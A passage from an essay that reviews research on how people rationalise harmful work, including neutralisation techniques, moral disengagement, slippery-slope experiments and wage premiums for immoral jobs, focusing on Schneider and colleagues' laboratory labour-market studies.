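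Ordinary rules already have exceptions. Most people who condemn killing accept it from soldiers in combat, and courts excuse someone who acted in self-defence or under compulsion. Delinquents stretch these defences further than a court would. Sykes and Matza called the results techniques of neutralisation, because they neutralise disapproval, including the delinquent's disapproval of himself. They described five, and each has an equivalent at work:

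- Denial of responsibility: a delinquent blames bad companions or unloving parents. A programmer says that her manager chose the customer and she only fixed bugs.
- Denial of injury: a car thief says he was borrowing the car. A cigarette salesman says that his customers would have smoked anyway.
- Denial of the victim: a vandal says that the teacher whose property he damaged was unfair and deserved it. A debt collector says that people who borrow recklessly deserve the threatening letters.
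- Condemnation of the condemners: a delinquent says that the police are corrupt. An arms worker says that the protesters at the gate rely on the army to protect them.
- Appeal to higher loyalties: a gang member says that he must always help a friend. An engineer says that she can't leave her team short of staff before a deadline.

Sykes and Matza argued that a rationalisation can come before a wrongful act and make it possible, although people usually think of it as something a wrongdoer adds afterwards to feel better. Someone applying for a job at a harmful organisation might therefore have her excuse ready before the interview. Sykes and Matza admitted that the evidence for their theory was scattered, and much of what they knew about delinquents' guilt came from the impressions of people who worked with delinquents.

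### Bandura's eight mechanisms

The psychologist Albert Bandura developed a similar theory for all kinds of harmful conduct. People normally keep to their own standards because they would criticise themselves for breaking them. Bandura argued that they can switch off this self-criticism without giving up the standards, and he called this moral disengagement. *Who Assuages Feelings of Guilt?* (Ljubičić, Ignjatović and Ilić, 2018), a study of juvenile delinquents in Serbia, describes his mechanisms of moral disengagement as almost identical to the five techniques. The right-hand column matches them to the techniques as the study does.

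| Bandura's mechanism | What a worker might say | Closest technique |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | "Our missiles keep the country safe." | Appeal to higher loyalties |
| Euphemistic labelling | "I work in effects delivery." | Appeal to higher loyalties |
| Advantageous comparison | "At least we don't make landmines." | Appeal to higher loyalties |
| Displacement of responsibility | "The general decides where it lands." | Denial of responsibility |
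| Diffusion of responsibility | "Two hundred of us wrote that code." | Denial of responsibility |
| Disregarding or distorting consequences | "Nobody has proved that the dust made him ill." | Denial of injury |
| Dehumanisation | "They're only dots on a screen." | Denial of the victim |
| Attribution of blame | "They shouldn't have let fighters into the village." | Denial of the victim |

Some of these pairs match only loosely. For example, a worker who calls bombing "effects delivery" seems to be hiding an injury more than appealing to a loyalty.

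Bandura also argued that each time someone does a harmful thing without much self-reproach, the next and slightly worse thing becomes easier, until she routinely does what she would once have refused to do. People probably differ in how readily this happens to them. *Moral disengagement in ethical decision making* (2008) surveyed 307 business and education students in three waves and found less moral disengagement among those with more empathy, and among those who saw being moral as a larger part of who they were.

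### Denials in four harmful industries

White, Bandura and Bero (2009), in *Moral disengagement in the corporate world*, looked for these mechanisms in industries that had injured people's health through tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride (a chemical used to make plastic) and silica dust, which scars the lungs. They coded internal documents and public statements about the companies' research for signs of moral disengagement. The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz shared papers they had collected from the lead, vinyl chloride and silica industries for their own work. All but one of the mechanisms appeared in every industry. For example, companies claimed a worthy purpose for their activities, disputed the harm, and disparaged their critics and victims.

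Four industries with very different products defended themselves in strikingly similar ways, but companies have reasons to deny harm that have nothing to do with anyone's conscience. A lawyer who disputes the evidence that lead poisons children may be trying to win a case, and may privately accept that it does. Internal documents are better evidence than public statements because their writers had less need to impress outsiders, though some will have expected a court to read them one day.

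The coding is also easier in hindsight. Readers now know that cigarettes kill, so a memo that plays down the danger looks like distortion. A company falsely accused of causing harm would also deny it, and might well criticise its accusers. Someone coding an AI company's documents today would have to decide which of its denials were false before calling them moral disengagement.

### Pride in stigmatised work

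Employees can get justifications for their work from their coworkers. In *How can you do it?*, Ashforth and Kreiner (1999) examined what sociologists call dirty work, meaning jobs that society considers physically, socially or morally tainted. Many people in these jobs think well of themselves and their occupation despite outsiders' contempt. Ashforth and Kreiner argue that the stigma draws workers together, and that the strong culture they form gives them more favourable ways to see the work.

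Workers can reframe the job by giving the tainted part a different meaning. At a missile factory, they might say they make deterrents. They can recalibrate by changing the standard they use to judge the work, for example by counting a year as good if few missiles missed. They can also refocus on parts of the job that carry no stigma, such as the physics or the apprenticeships. They also choose whom to compare themselves with, and give less weight to outsiders' opinions. *Identity dynamics in occupational dirty work* later extended the account from intensely stigmatised occupations to a broader range of jobs.

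This theory is about disgrace, which was also Adam Smith's subject, and disgrace is a poor measure of harm. A gravedigger who ignores people's disgust is not deceiving himself, because the disgust is unreasonable. The missile workers could also be right to ignore their critics. The danger is that the same habits work equally well whether or not the critics are right. If everyone on a team has learned to discount outsiders, few of them will take a newcomer's doubts seriously. This is one way she could absorb her colleagues' values, as MacAskill feared.

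### Small steps and sudden offers

If justification moves people's limits, people should go further when the temptation grows slowly, because each step needs only a small excuse. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues tested this in *The Slippery Slope* (2015). The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of the experiments, in which 73 students solved three rounds of maths problems, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. They didn't know that hidden codes on the sheets would let the researchers match each student's answers to the money taken.

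| Group | Pay per correct answer, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | $0.25 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Abrupt | nothing | nothing | $2.50 |
| Constant | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

The students whose pay rose gradually cheated at about twice the rate of the others. In the last round, everyone could gain the same amount by cheating, so the size of that gain cannot explain the difference. Just before the last opportunity to cheat, Welsh and colleagues also asked participants how far they agreed with various excuses. Gradual increases made people agree more, and those who agreed more went on to cheat more. With 73 students in three groups, though, the size of the effect is uncertain.

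Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) found the reverse when they studied bribery. In the four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, people were more likely to commit severe corruption if they could do it at once than if they had to work up to it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, players competed in rounds of bidding and could bribe a public official. On the gradual route, a player first invited the official to a banquet, which secured an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and could then offer a holiday to secure it in all of them. On the abrupt route, a player could buy the full advantage in one step for the same total cost.

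These results may be compatible, because the steps differed. In the maths experiment, the wrong of claiming undeserved money stayed the same while the reward grew. In the bribery game, the act got worse, and a player on the gradual route had to decide to do wrong twice. Perhaps a player who went straight to a large bribe needed only one excuse. Both sets of experiments count against the idea that each person has a fixed limit on what she will do, since people who reached the same temptation by different routes behaved differently.

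Someone who accepts a weapons job makes a single decision, but someone whose employer slowly takes on military customers may never face a clear choice. Not everyone accepts such gradual change, as Sofia Liguori's resignation from DeepMind shows.

### When cheating becomes routine

Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, studied how people respond to repeated temptation. In their pilot, 36 students looked at clusters of dots for a second at a time and reported whether more of them were on the left or the right. After a practice round, the students earned 0.5 cents whenever they answered "left" and 5 cents whenever they answered "right", whether or not they were correct. When more dots were on the left, they answered "right" 9 per cent of the time in practice and 51 per cent of the time in the paid round. Nineteen of the 36 eventually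 switched to giving the better-paid answer every time for the rest of the round. They also answered faster after the switch, which suggests that they had stopped considering each case.

In the next experiment, 15 of 78 students switched to continuous cheating. All 78 could then choose to do another round for a flat 2.5 cents an answer, which removed the temptation to cheat but paid less than an honest player would earn under the unequal rates. Fifty-six per cent chose it, including a third of the continuous cheaters. Those who took the flat rate no longer showed any bias in their answers.

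Seeing a record of their own behaviour also held people back. In a third experiment, with 79 participants, some saw a running total of their earnings and others saw how many times they had answered "left" and "right". Of those who saw their earnings, 45 per cent cheated continuously, compared with 10 per cent of those who saw their answer counts.

After that experiment, the people who had cheated continuously rated their own behaviour as less ethical than the others rated theirs. When Reeck and Ariely described continuous cheating to them, they considered it just as inappropriate as everyone else did. Their standards had apparently not changed, although they had stopped acting on them. Sykes and Matza would have expected this, since the delinquents they described believed in the rules they broke. The result suggests that what a worker at a harmful organisation judges to be wrong can differ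 from what would make her stop. If so, asking her what she disapproves of will not reveal where she would stop.

Some participants cheated continuously from the first trial instead of becoming dishonest gradually, so they may have arrived willing to cheat. Money worries may matter too. Reeck and Ariely reanalysed another team's experiment, in which 89 people played a rigged slot machine before each round of the dots task and either won or lost $2.50 every time. Those who lost were more likely to become continuous cheaters. If the same holds for workers, bad luck can make a worker less scrupulous as well as leave her with worse alternatives. But people who misreport dots for a few cents cheat only an experimenter, so their behaviour is not a safe guide to how people act when their work could get someone killed.

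### Judging the work after seeing the pay

Carla changed her mind because the salary affected her judgement of the work. Gneezy and colleagues studied this kind of effect in *Bribing the Self* (2020), using a game in which an adviser recommends an investment to a client. Two members of that team, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, repeated and extended the experiment in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2023), a series of studies with more than 9,000 advisers.

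Each adviser recommended one of two products. Product A was an urn with three balls worth $2 and two worth nothing, so a random draw was worth $1.20 on average. Product B was equally likely to be a good urn, with four $2 balls out of five, or a bad one, with two. The adviser was shown one ball drawn from B as a clue to which urn it was, and earned a 15-cent commission for recommending a particular product.

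Suppose the commission was for B and the ball was worth nothing. The chance that B is the bad urn rises from a half to three quarters, because a bad urn is three times as likely to produce a worthless ball. A draw from B is then worth:

(0.75 × $0.80) + (0.25 × $1.60) = $1.00

The client would expect to lose 20 cents by taking B instead of A, so the adviser could earn the 15 cents only by giving bad advice.

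Saccardo and Serra-Garcia randomly varied whether advisers learned about the commission before or after they saw the ball. Every adviser knew both facts before recommending a product. When the two conflicted, 79 per cent of those who saw the commission first recommended the product that earned them a commission, compared with 62 per cent of those who saw the ball first. When there was no conflict, the order made almost no difference (89 and 86 per cent). Advisers who learned both facts at once behaved like those who saw the commission first. Anduril's advertisement also shows applicants the duties and the salary together.

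Some advisers seemed to know that the order would affect them. In further experiments, advisers could choose the order, though their choice was sometimes overridden at random. When seeing the commission first cost 5 cents, 41 per cent paid, compared with 30 per cent when seeing the ball first cost the same. Advisers who had behaved more selfishly in a separate task were more likely to want the commission first. In a new task later, 54.5 per cent of those who had preferred to see the ball first chose not to learn about their commission until they had given their advice, compared with 31 per cent of those who had preferred to see the commission first.

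Advisers who asked to see the commission before the ball, and did, gave more self-serving advice than those who made the same request but were shown the ball first by chance. The more tempting order still affected advisers who had chosen it, although philosophers have doubted that people can deceive themselves on purpose, because they would know what they were doing.

The order in which advisers saw the information explained only part of the bad advice. Sixty-two per cent recommended the worse product even after judging the clue without knowing their commission, so most advisers apparently didn't need a distorted judgement to take the money. Some of the difference between the two orders may also arise because people pay less attention to whatever comes second. Advisers gave less weight to clues that conflicted with their commission than to clues that agreed with it, but Saccardo and Serra-Garcia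 found only weak signs that seeing the commission first strengthened this bias. Raising the stakes tenfold or a hundredfold did not significantly change the effect of the order, though even a $15 commission is much smaller than a salary.

### A rationalisation can be true

Someone who defends working for an arms company can accept all these findings and still object that they don't show she is wrong. Sykes and Matza said they were concerned with what an excuse does for the delinquent, not with whether it is valid. Every statement in the table of Bandura's mechanisms could be true. For example, an engineer who built fighter planes in Britain in 1940 could truthfully say that her work kept the country safe. A bank clerk who opens the vault at gunpoint is right to deny responsibility.

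*A Model of Neutralization Techniques* quotes a remark that neutralisations are "universally condemned while being universally used". If everybody uses them, people with good reasons use them too, so a listener learns little about the speaker from hearing one. People can also rationalise a refusal. George the chemist might turn down the job because he doubts that he is good enough for the laboratory, but tell himself that his conscience forbids it.

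Evidence that someone is rationalising is a reason to rely less on her word. A listener who suspects an engineer at Anduril of rationalising should give less weight to her claim that the company's software saves civilians, but would still have to check the casualty records to find out whether it does.

### Telling a reason from a rationalisation

It is useful evidence if a person held their reason for taking a job before the offer came. An engineer who argued for stronger defences as a student, when nobody was paying her to, probably didn't adopt the view for the money. She must have held it before the job first tempted her, not just before she signed, since people can prepare excuses in advance. A reason that appears later suggests that she adopted it to fit the job, but this is weaker evidence, because interviews can teach an applicant things about a company that she couldn't have known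 before.

It also helps to ask whether the reason would ever forbid anything. "Someone else would do it" permits almost any job that other people would take, whether or not the argument is sound. By contrast, an engineer who says she works on targeting software because a human approves every strike has implied that she should stop if her employer drops human approval. If she stays after that, she has either found a new reason or never relied on the old one.

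Even then, an engineer who stays may have meant the reason she gave. Suppose 100 engineers give this reason and half of them mean it. After the company drops human approval, 30 of those who meant it resign, and so do 5 of the others. Of the 65 who stay, 20 meant what they said, and perhaps stayed because they had mortgages. An observer who called all 65 insincere would be wrong about nearly a third of them. There are better grounds for suspicion when someone replaces her reason several times, always with another that lets her stay.

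Another test is whether she accepts the same reason from people she doesn't sympathise with. If only the general is responsible for where her missile lands, engineers in a hostile country are equally innocent of what their missiles do. It also matters whether she asks to read the military contract before accepting the job, since someone protecting a comfortable belief would avoid the risk of learning something unwelcome. She could go further and write down her opinion of the company before she asks about the salary, much as some of the advisers paid to see the ball first.

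These tests can only make one explanation more likely than another. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia could show that the order of information changed people's advice because they assigned the order at random across a large group. If seeing the commission first made nobody more honest, about 17 of every 79 advisers who saw it first and took the money would have given honest advice had they seen the ball first. The other 62 would have taken the money either way, and the experiment cannot show which advisers belong to which group. A person deciding on a job does so only once, and nobody can observe what she would have thought of the work at a lower salary.

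## What pay does to willingness

Researchers can ask people to imagine the same job at two salaries, and they can compare what different employers pay. The economist Robert Frank tried both at Cornell University. He asked students how much extra pay they would want from a less responsible employer. Payslips don't record this difference between two reservation wages (the lowest pay a person would accept for each job), so asking is a direct way to measure it. But students give up nothing by answering, and those who want to seem principled have a reason to name a large sum.

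Hypothetical choices can still be informative. Wiswall and Zafar (2016), in *Preference for the Workplace, Investment in Human Capital, and Gender*, used them to measure how much people value flexible work, job stability and earnings growth, and found that the answers were related to the jobs people actually chose. But people may answer questions about flexible hours more candidly than questions about working for a tobacco company, because there is little shame in wanting flexible hours.

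Frank also studied what Cornell graduates earned. According to the IZA World of Labor review *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, the study combined graduates' salaries and employers with university records of their courses and grades, and with other people's ratings of how socially responsible each job and employer seemed. Among graduates of the same sex with similar courses and grades, those in more responsible jobs earned substantially less. The gap was about the same for men and women, though women were much more likely to be in the responsible jobs.

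Benedict, McClough and McClough (2006), in *The price of morals*, doubt that recent graduates are the right people to study. Someone a year or two out of university has had little chance to learn how much pay she gives up by following her conscience, and her preferences may still be forming. For example, a graduate who takes a badly paid job at a charity at 22 may leave it for a bank at 25.

### Swiss wages

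Schneider and colleagues, in a paper since published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, looked for a pay premium for work seen as immoral among workers of all ages. They matched people's ratings of how immoral industries are with the hourly wages employees reported to the Swiss Labour Force Survey between 2010 and 2016.

The researchers chose the first 20 industries themselves, before looking at any wages, and included six that they expected people to condemn. In case they had still favoured industries that suited their hypothesis, they had research assistants who did not know the research question pick another 50. The table shows how much higher wages were when an industry's perceived immorality was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely a set of numbers varies).

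| Who chose the industries | Who rated them | Wage reports | Higher wage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 177 students | 32,638 | 14.8% | 6.7 to 22.9% |
| Their assistants | 45 students | 47,935 | 7.4% | 2.0 to 12.9% |
| Their assistants | 303 members of the public | 47,935 | 9.1% | 5.3 to 13.0% |

For someone earning 40 francs an hour (a franc was worth about a dollar), these estimates amount to 3 to 6 francs. They allow for differences in age, sex, nationality, experience, working hours, managerial duties and location, and in the industry's size and sales.

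Schneider and colleagues accept that an unobserved factor might explain the gap. Two of the six condemned industries on the first list were banking and credit, which may pay well because the work is demanding or because banks make large profits. On the assistants' list, the five industries classed as immoral included meat processing and poultry processing, which may partly explain why the premium was smaller. High pay could also affect the ratings by making an industry look immoral, since people who resent what bankers earn may judge banking more harshly.

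Research on narrower occupations has the same difficulty. Schneider and colleagues cite a study that found a pay premium in prostitution, but say it is unclear whether the extra pay compensates for the work's perceived immorality or its other unpleasant features. More directly, British American Tobacco and Philip Morris have both told shareholders that the tobacco industry's image makes it harder to recruit. Recruiters also reported that Facebook struggled to attract talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data. These reports are anecdotal, but they describe the shortage of willing workers that would push wages up.

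The Swiss figures fit the view that enough pay overcomes reluctance. But the size of a pay premium depends on how much it takes to attract the last workers hired, so we can't tell from these figures how many people objected to the work in the first place.

### An experiment with dishonest advice

Schneider and colleagues ran a laboratory labour market in Zurich in 2017 to vary the morality of the work while holding everything else fixed. The 240 participants came mostly from the city's two universities. All of them first read about children with malaria and the treatments they need. The researchers had set aside a donation to UNICEF for those treatments, and participants' actions could raise or lower the amount.

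Before the market opened, participants played a game that measured their honesty. They said what number they would report to another person for every possible roll of a die, and earned 5 francs plus the number reported. Someone who rolled a 1 could earn 6 francs by admitting it or 11 by claiming a 6. If the other person believed a false report, that person earned nothing and the donation covered one fewer child's treatment. Sixty-six participants lied for gain at least once and never lied in a way that reduced their earnings. Of the other 174, all but 13 told the truth about every roll.

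The participants then competed in groups of six to be hired as advisers. An adviser recommended one of ten options to a client, a stranger the researchers would later recruit on campus. Nine options paid the client 1 franc and added a malaria treatment to the donation. The tenth paid the client nothing and removed a treatment. In 12 groups, the job was to recommend one of the nine good options. In the other 28, it was to recommend the bad one, on a form with the statement that it "will save the highest number of children" and bring the client the most money.

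The market ran for 15 rounds:

1. Each participant decided whether to offer to work and, if so, named the lowest wage they would accept, up to 50 francs. They could ask for a separate wage for a second piece of work.
2. A computer, playing the part of six firms, compared these requests with what the firms would pay and hired the cheapest workers. Everyone it hired in that round received the same wage.
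3. The computer subtracted a fixed cost from each worker's earnings, 2.50 francs for the first piece of work and 5.50 for the second, to represent effort.
4. Everyone in the group saw the others' photographs, along with who had worked and what they had earned. Those who had been hired then filled in their forms.

Each dishonest form did little harm on average. A client who chose at random had a 90 per cent chance of adding a treatment and a 10 per cent chance of removing one, an average gain of 0.8. A client who followed the dishonest advice removed one, which was 1.8 treatments worse than choosing at random. Only a quarter of the forms went to a client, and clients followed the advice 84 per cent of the time, so a dishonest form reduced the number of treatments by a little under 0.4 on average.

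In the groups with honest work, people almost always offered to do it, refusing only three times in all the rounds. When the job was to deceive, the participants who had lied about the die offered to work 90.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent for the rest. The liars had a job in 76 per cent of rounds, and the others in 50 per cent.

Dishonest work also paid more. The wage for honest advice settled at about 2.90 francs, close to what Schneider and colleagues had calculated for workers who cared only about money. The wage for dishonest advice was between 1.50 and 3 francs higher, and the gap grew over the rounds. The researchers assigned people to the two kinds of market at random, so banks' profits or long hours cannot explain this premium, though they might explain the one in the Swiss data.

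### People with a price and people who never offered

Most of the honest participants were willing to give dishonest advice for a little extra pay. Those who offered to do so asked for 4.14 francs on average, about 1.20 francs more than the 2.91 francs that honest participants wanted for giving honest advice. The dishonest advice meant telling a stranger a lie that might deprive a child of treatment. These participants had just refused to lie about a die for up to 5 francs, so their honesty in that game was a poor guide to whether they would lie as part of a job.

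Yet 21.5 per cent of the honest group never offered to do the dishonest work in any of the 15 rounds, although they could have asked for 50 francs each time. Among the liars, 4.3 per cent never offered. Overall, about one in six of the people who faced the dishonest job never offered to do it.

Those who believe everyone has a price can still explain these refusals. Dishonest advice was earning roughly 5 or 6 francs, so someone who would have lied for 40 had almost no chance of getting it and may not have bothered to ask. That explains less well why the people who never offered also stayed out of the first round, when nobody had seen what the work paid and they had nothing to lose by asking for 50 francs. But 50 francs is still a small sum, and a student who won't lie for that much might do so for a far larger amount.

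Those who think some work is wrong at any pay would expect the refusers to behave as they did. They stayed out round after round while other students collected wages, and the difference between the two groups did not shrink significantly over time. This also counts against the view that people adjust their limits to suit their interests, since watching others profit should weaken their scruples. But fifteen rounds in an afternoon may be too few for that to happen.

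The refusers' reasons are harder to establish. Any of them may have wanted to protect the donation, since each unfilled job meant that one fewer client received bad advice. (In Schneider and colleagues' later experiment, with gun charities, refusing protected nothing.) The photographs might also have made people worry about their reputations, though in an earlier check with students from the same pool, participants failed to recognise the person in a photograph 99 per cent of the time. As far as the experiment shows, none of these students had built a life around malaria treatment, so none is really comparable to George the chemist, with his lifelong opposition to the weapons.

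Participants had completed an online survey four to seven days earlier, and their answers suggest that their behaviour in the laboratory was related to their career preferences. At the start of the survey, before any mention of morality, they said how willing they were to work in 20 industries and for 26 well-known organisations, including Nestlé, Credit Suisse, Philip Morris and the Red Cross. Those who later lied about the die were more willing than the others to work for employers that a separate group had rated as immoral, but there was little sign of a difference for neutral employers. Participants who took more of the dishonest jobs in the laboratory had also said they were more willing to work in immoral industries.

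The differences were modest, no more than about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 for any employer. The survey supports the prediction that less scrupulous people drift towards such employers, but because it asked about willingness without specifying a salary, it cannot show how much employers would have to pay to recruit more scrupulous people.

### Accepting less for work that does good

If harmful employers have to pay more, admirable ones might be able to pay less. Many studies have looked for this discount, and their results conflict.

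One of the largest studies covered more than 100,000 full-time employees in Norway. IZA World of Labor reports that companies with a stronger reputation for social responsibility paid substantially less, after allowing for education, family status, industry and other differences. Almost the whole gap was among men, and women earned only slightly less at such companies or no less. The Cornell data, by contrast, had shown a similar gap for both sexes. The review suggests that women may more often have the socially responsible jobs within a company, and that the Norwegian job categories were too broad to show this.

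Other studies have found lower pay for particular kinds of good work. Schneider and colleagues cite one by Krueger, Metzger and Wu, in which companies and sectors with better environmental ratings paid less for the same occupation, and another by Hu and Hirsh, in which people would accept a lower salary for work they found more meaningful. In Uganda, religious non-profit clinics hired qualified medical staff for less than the market wage. But general comparisons of non-profit and commercial employers have had mixed results, and in Schneider and colleagues' later experiment, work that helped a good cause paid no less than neutral work.

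Benedict and colleagues tried to improve on the Cornell evidence with a 1998 survey of 440 members of an American association of business economists. Those at commercial employers earned $105,475 on average, 38 per cent more than the $76,515 earned by those in universities, government and other non-profit organisations. After a statistical correction for the kind of person who chooses each sector, the gap grew to almost 150 per cent. The estimate deserves caution because it changes so much with the method.

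They also grouped employers by how morally satisfying students expected the work to be, and found that economists in the top group earned less than those in the other two. Of the 84 economists in the top group, 58 were academics. Universities offer long holidays and the freedom to choose what to research, and many economists would give up some pay for those whether or not they thought the work did any good. Oddly, finance and government both fell into the middle group.

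Benedict and colleagues point out that some people take lower-paid but morally satisfying jobs because they prefer them, and others because nobody offered them anything better paid. They describe two studies of American lawyers. Weisbrod (1983) found that the larger the gap between what a lawyer could earn in private practice and in public sector law, the more likely that lawyer was to be in private practice, so pay did influence some of them. But the public sector lawyers knew how much less they earned and did not regret their choice. Goddeeris (1988) reanalysed the data, allowing for differences between the people who chose each kind of law, and found that a smaller pay gap remained.

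Experiments can avoid this problem, because researchers decide who learns what about the employer. Columbia Business School describes one in which the researcher Burbano studied people bidding for work on online marketplaces. Workers who learned about an employer's social responsibility asked for 44 per cent less than they otherwise would have for the same position. This discount is far larger than the premium for immoral work in the Swiss data.

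The workers may, however, have accepted less pay because they expected better treatment, rather than for a clear conscience. Burbano found that even purely self-interested people prefer socially responsible employers, and attributes this to their guess that a company that is good to the community will probably be good to its staff. Freelancers have more reason than most to rely on such a guess, since a client they have never met can refuse to pay or leave them a bad review. Burbano acknowledges that online gig work does not represent the whole job market, though Columbia Business School also reports an argument that full-time employees might give up even more pay.

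Even strong evidence that people accept lower pay for greener or more meaningful jobs would reveal little about their limits on harmful work, because the wish to do good and the refusal to do harm can vary separately. An engineer might take 10 per cent less to write software for a children's hospital and still want nothing extra to write it for a missile company, because she is drawn to hospitals but doesn't object to missiles. Another might not care about doing good at work but refuse to do harm.

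### What makes refusing expensive

People with the same scruples can lose very different amounts of money by acting on them. NYU Stern's *Research Scholar Robert Frank highlights the factors that contribute to career satisfaction* excerpts a newspaper column in which Frank warned that "moral satisfaction alone won't pay the rent" and advised people to develop deep expertise at something others value highly. An expert can also afford to refuse work they object to, a benefit Frank didn't mention there.

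Suppose three equally skilled engineers work for a company that starts selling targeting software to an air force. Each earns $200,000 a year and minds the new work as much as a $60,000 pay cut, so staying is worth $140,000 a year to each of them before considering their individual circumstances.

| Engineer | Circumstances | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elif | Has an offer from a hospital software company | $140,000 | $170,000 | Leaves |
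| Farid | Has the same offer, but will receive $50,000 in shares if he stays for the year | $190,000 | $170,000 | Stays |
| Grace | Has a work visa tied to this employer, and would have to move her family abroad | $140,000 | $110,000 | Stays |

Colleagues might admire Elif and think less of Farid and Grace, although all three mind the work equally. But Farid and Grace stay for quite different reasons. Farid's unvested shares, which he has been promised but will lose if he resigns, are a form of pay. He has the same choices as Elif plus $50,000, and he takes the money. The price view describes him well. If he leaves when the shares arrive, he has sold the company one more year of work. If the company promises him new shares every year, he may never be able to leave without losing some.

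Grace would do the targeting work for $170,000, while Elif would want $230,000. Nobody is offering Grace anything extra. Her minimum is lower only because her best alternative is worse, as was true of Ben, who took the weapons job once he was laid off. "Less freedom" describes her position more accurately than "weaker scruples".

Debt can make it hard for a worker to resign, whether or not she is partly responsible for her situation. Someone who borrowed to pay for a degree or an operation may be unable to manage on a smaller salary for even a few months. Someone who bought an expensive house after joining the company has the same problem, but she helped to create it. If she already suspected that she might one day want to resign, she bears some responsibility for making that harder, even if she cannot afford to leave now.

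Dependants make it harder to say whether pay has lowered a person's limit or reduced his freedom. A father who would resign if he lived alone may stay because much of the hardship would fall on his children, who had no say in the decision. He still objects to the work and could still leave, but his objection conflicts with his duty to his family. George the chemist faces the same conflict, and people who admire him for refusing can also respect a father who stays.

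After layoffs, more people are looking for work, so an engineer who resigns will probably wait longer for an offer and accept a worse one. Her employer will also find it easier to replace her, so her resignation does less to slow the work. A strike by workers whom the company can't easily replace would have more effect, but people are less likely to join one when they fear for their jobs.

What people do once the pressure lifts can help show why they stayed. If Grace gets permanent residence and resigns within a few months, the visa was probably what kept her. If she stays, the visa may never have mattered much, or her view of the work may have changed since she started. Hardship might also weaken her scruples, as losing money seemed to do to the players of the rigged slot machine. She could then not be free to leave in her first year and no longer want to by her third.

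## Whether people care about outcomes or about taking part

Elif, who leaves the targeting company for a hospital software firm, might go because she wants fewer people to die or because she doesn't want to help kill them. Learning that an equally good engineer was ready to take over her work would remove most of the first reason's force without weakening the second. MacAskill's case for taking harmful jobs is addressed to people who care about outcomes. Williams and Kutz give reasons for refusing that can still hold when someone else would do the work just as well.

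Wages and resignations rarely show which motive someone has, because the two motives lead to different choices only when the work is replaceable.

| What the worker cares about | If refusing prevents the harm | If someone else would do the same harm | If someone else would do more harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Pay and outcomes | May refuse | Accepts | Accepts, perhaps for less pay |
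| Pay and taking part | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |

### A job that always gets done

In the first laboratory study by Schneider and colleagues, an unfilled job spared a client some bad advice, so participants had a reason not to take the job whether they cared about outcomes or about taking part. The researchers removed the reason based on outcomes in a second study, with 354 participants in Zurich in late 2023. Participants first played a similar game in which they reported a die roll, and 190 lied for gain and 164 did not.

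Participants then worked in groups of six for 12 rounds, doing two pieces of work in each. Most of the work was harmless: they moved a Lego brick, for 1.10 francs the first time and 0.50 the second. But every round also included four "gun jobs", and participants named the wage they would want for one. In 24 of the groups, the gun job was harmful and had two parts:

1. The worker chose a false statement, that gun violence is a rare cause of death for American children, for the researchers to show to people in the United States.
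2. She swapped Lego bricks to move 0.60 francs from Everytown for Gun Safety to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns against gun regulation. She could move only 0.40 francs if she gave up 0.20 of her own pay.

If too few participants would do the gun jobs for less than 15 francs, a computer did them and always moved the full 0.60. Refusing therefore could not prevent any false statement or transfer. A worker who took the job could reduce the harm by moving 0.20 francs less, which left Everytown 0.20 better off and the NRA 0.20 worse off. So someone who cared about the donations had a reason to offer to do the job, and even someone unwilling to give up the 0.20 had no reason to refuse for the sake of the outcome.

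In another 23 groups, the gun job had a good effect. The worker chose a true statement and moved 0.40 francs from the NRA to Everytown, or 0.60 if she gave up 0.20 of her pay. Giving up the same amount of pay improved the outcome equally in both jobs, so a person who cared only about money and outcomes should have found them equally attractive. In the last 12 groups, the gun job affected nobody.

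| Gun job | Honest participants offered | Liars offered | Average wage honest participants asked | Average wage liars asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 79.4% of the time | 96.8% | 1.98 francs | 1.13 francs |
| Helpful | 96.3% | 97.8% | 0.81 francs | 0.76 francs |
| Neutral | 98.0% | 97.1% | 1.28 francs | 1.13 francs |

Honest participants were less willing to work than liars only when the job was harmful, and liars were 21.5 percentage points more likely to end up doing the harmful job. In the last five rounds, the harmful job paid an average of 0.95 francs, about 1.6 times the wage for the helpful job and nearly twice the 0.50 francs that Schneider and colleagues had predicted for workers who cared only about money.

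Concern about outcomes cannot explain why honest participants in the second study turned down the harmful job 21 per cent of the time. But they offered to do it the rest of the time, so any aversion to taking part was usually too weak to stop them. In the first study, honest participants stayed out 38 per cent of the time. Some of them may have been protecting the donation, but the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how many, because the studies also differed in the charities, the pay and the other work available.

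### Paying to do less harm

Schneider and colleagues expected workers in the helpful job to make the 0.20-franc sacrifice more often, because honest people would avoid the harmful job. Across the two jobs, honest workers did make the sacrifice more often than liars, 40 per cent of the time against 16 per cent. Contrary to the prediction, however, workers in the harmful job made it more often than those in the helpful job, 34 per cent of the time against 17 per cent, a difference of 17.2 points.

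The researchers offer three tentative explanations. The harmful job paid more, so its workers could better afford to be generous. When the researchers allowed for wages, the difference shrank to 9.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Workers in the harmful job may also have wanted to repair their opinion of themselves (moral cleansing), and those in the helpful job may have felt they had already done enough good to keep the money (moral licensing). The experiment was not designed to test these last two explanations.

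If moral cleansing is part of the explanation, some of the people who reduced the harm were acting on a participation motive, trying to make up for their own part in it. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes insiders will reform harmful organisations, because guilt about taking part can lead them to reduce harm. But two-thirds of the time, workers in the harmful job passed up a chance to reduce the harm at little cost.

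The refusals also had a small downside. Suppose a liar takes a harmful job that an honest person turned down, and each would make the sacrifice as often as their group did overall. The sacrifice then becomes 24 percentage points less likely. Each sacrifice narrows the gap between the two charities by 0.40 francs, so the refusal leaves the NRA about 0.10 francs further ahead on average.

### Markets and the price of a mouse

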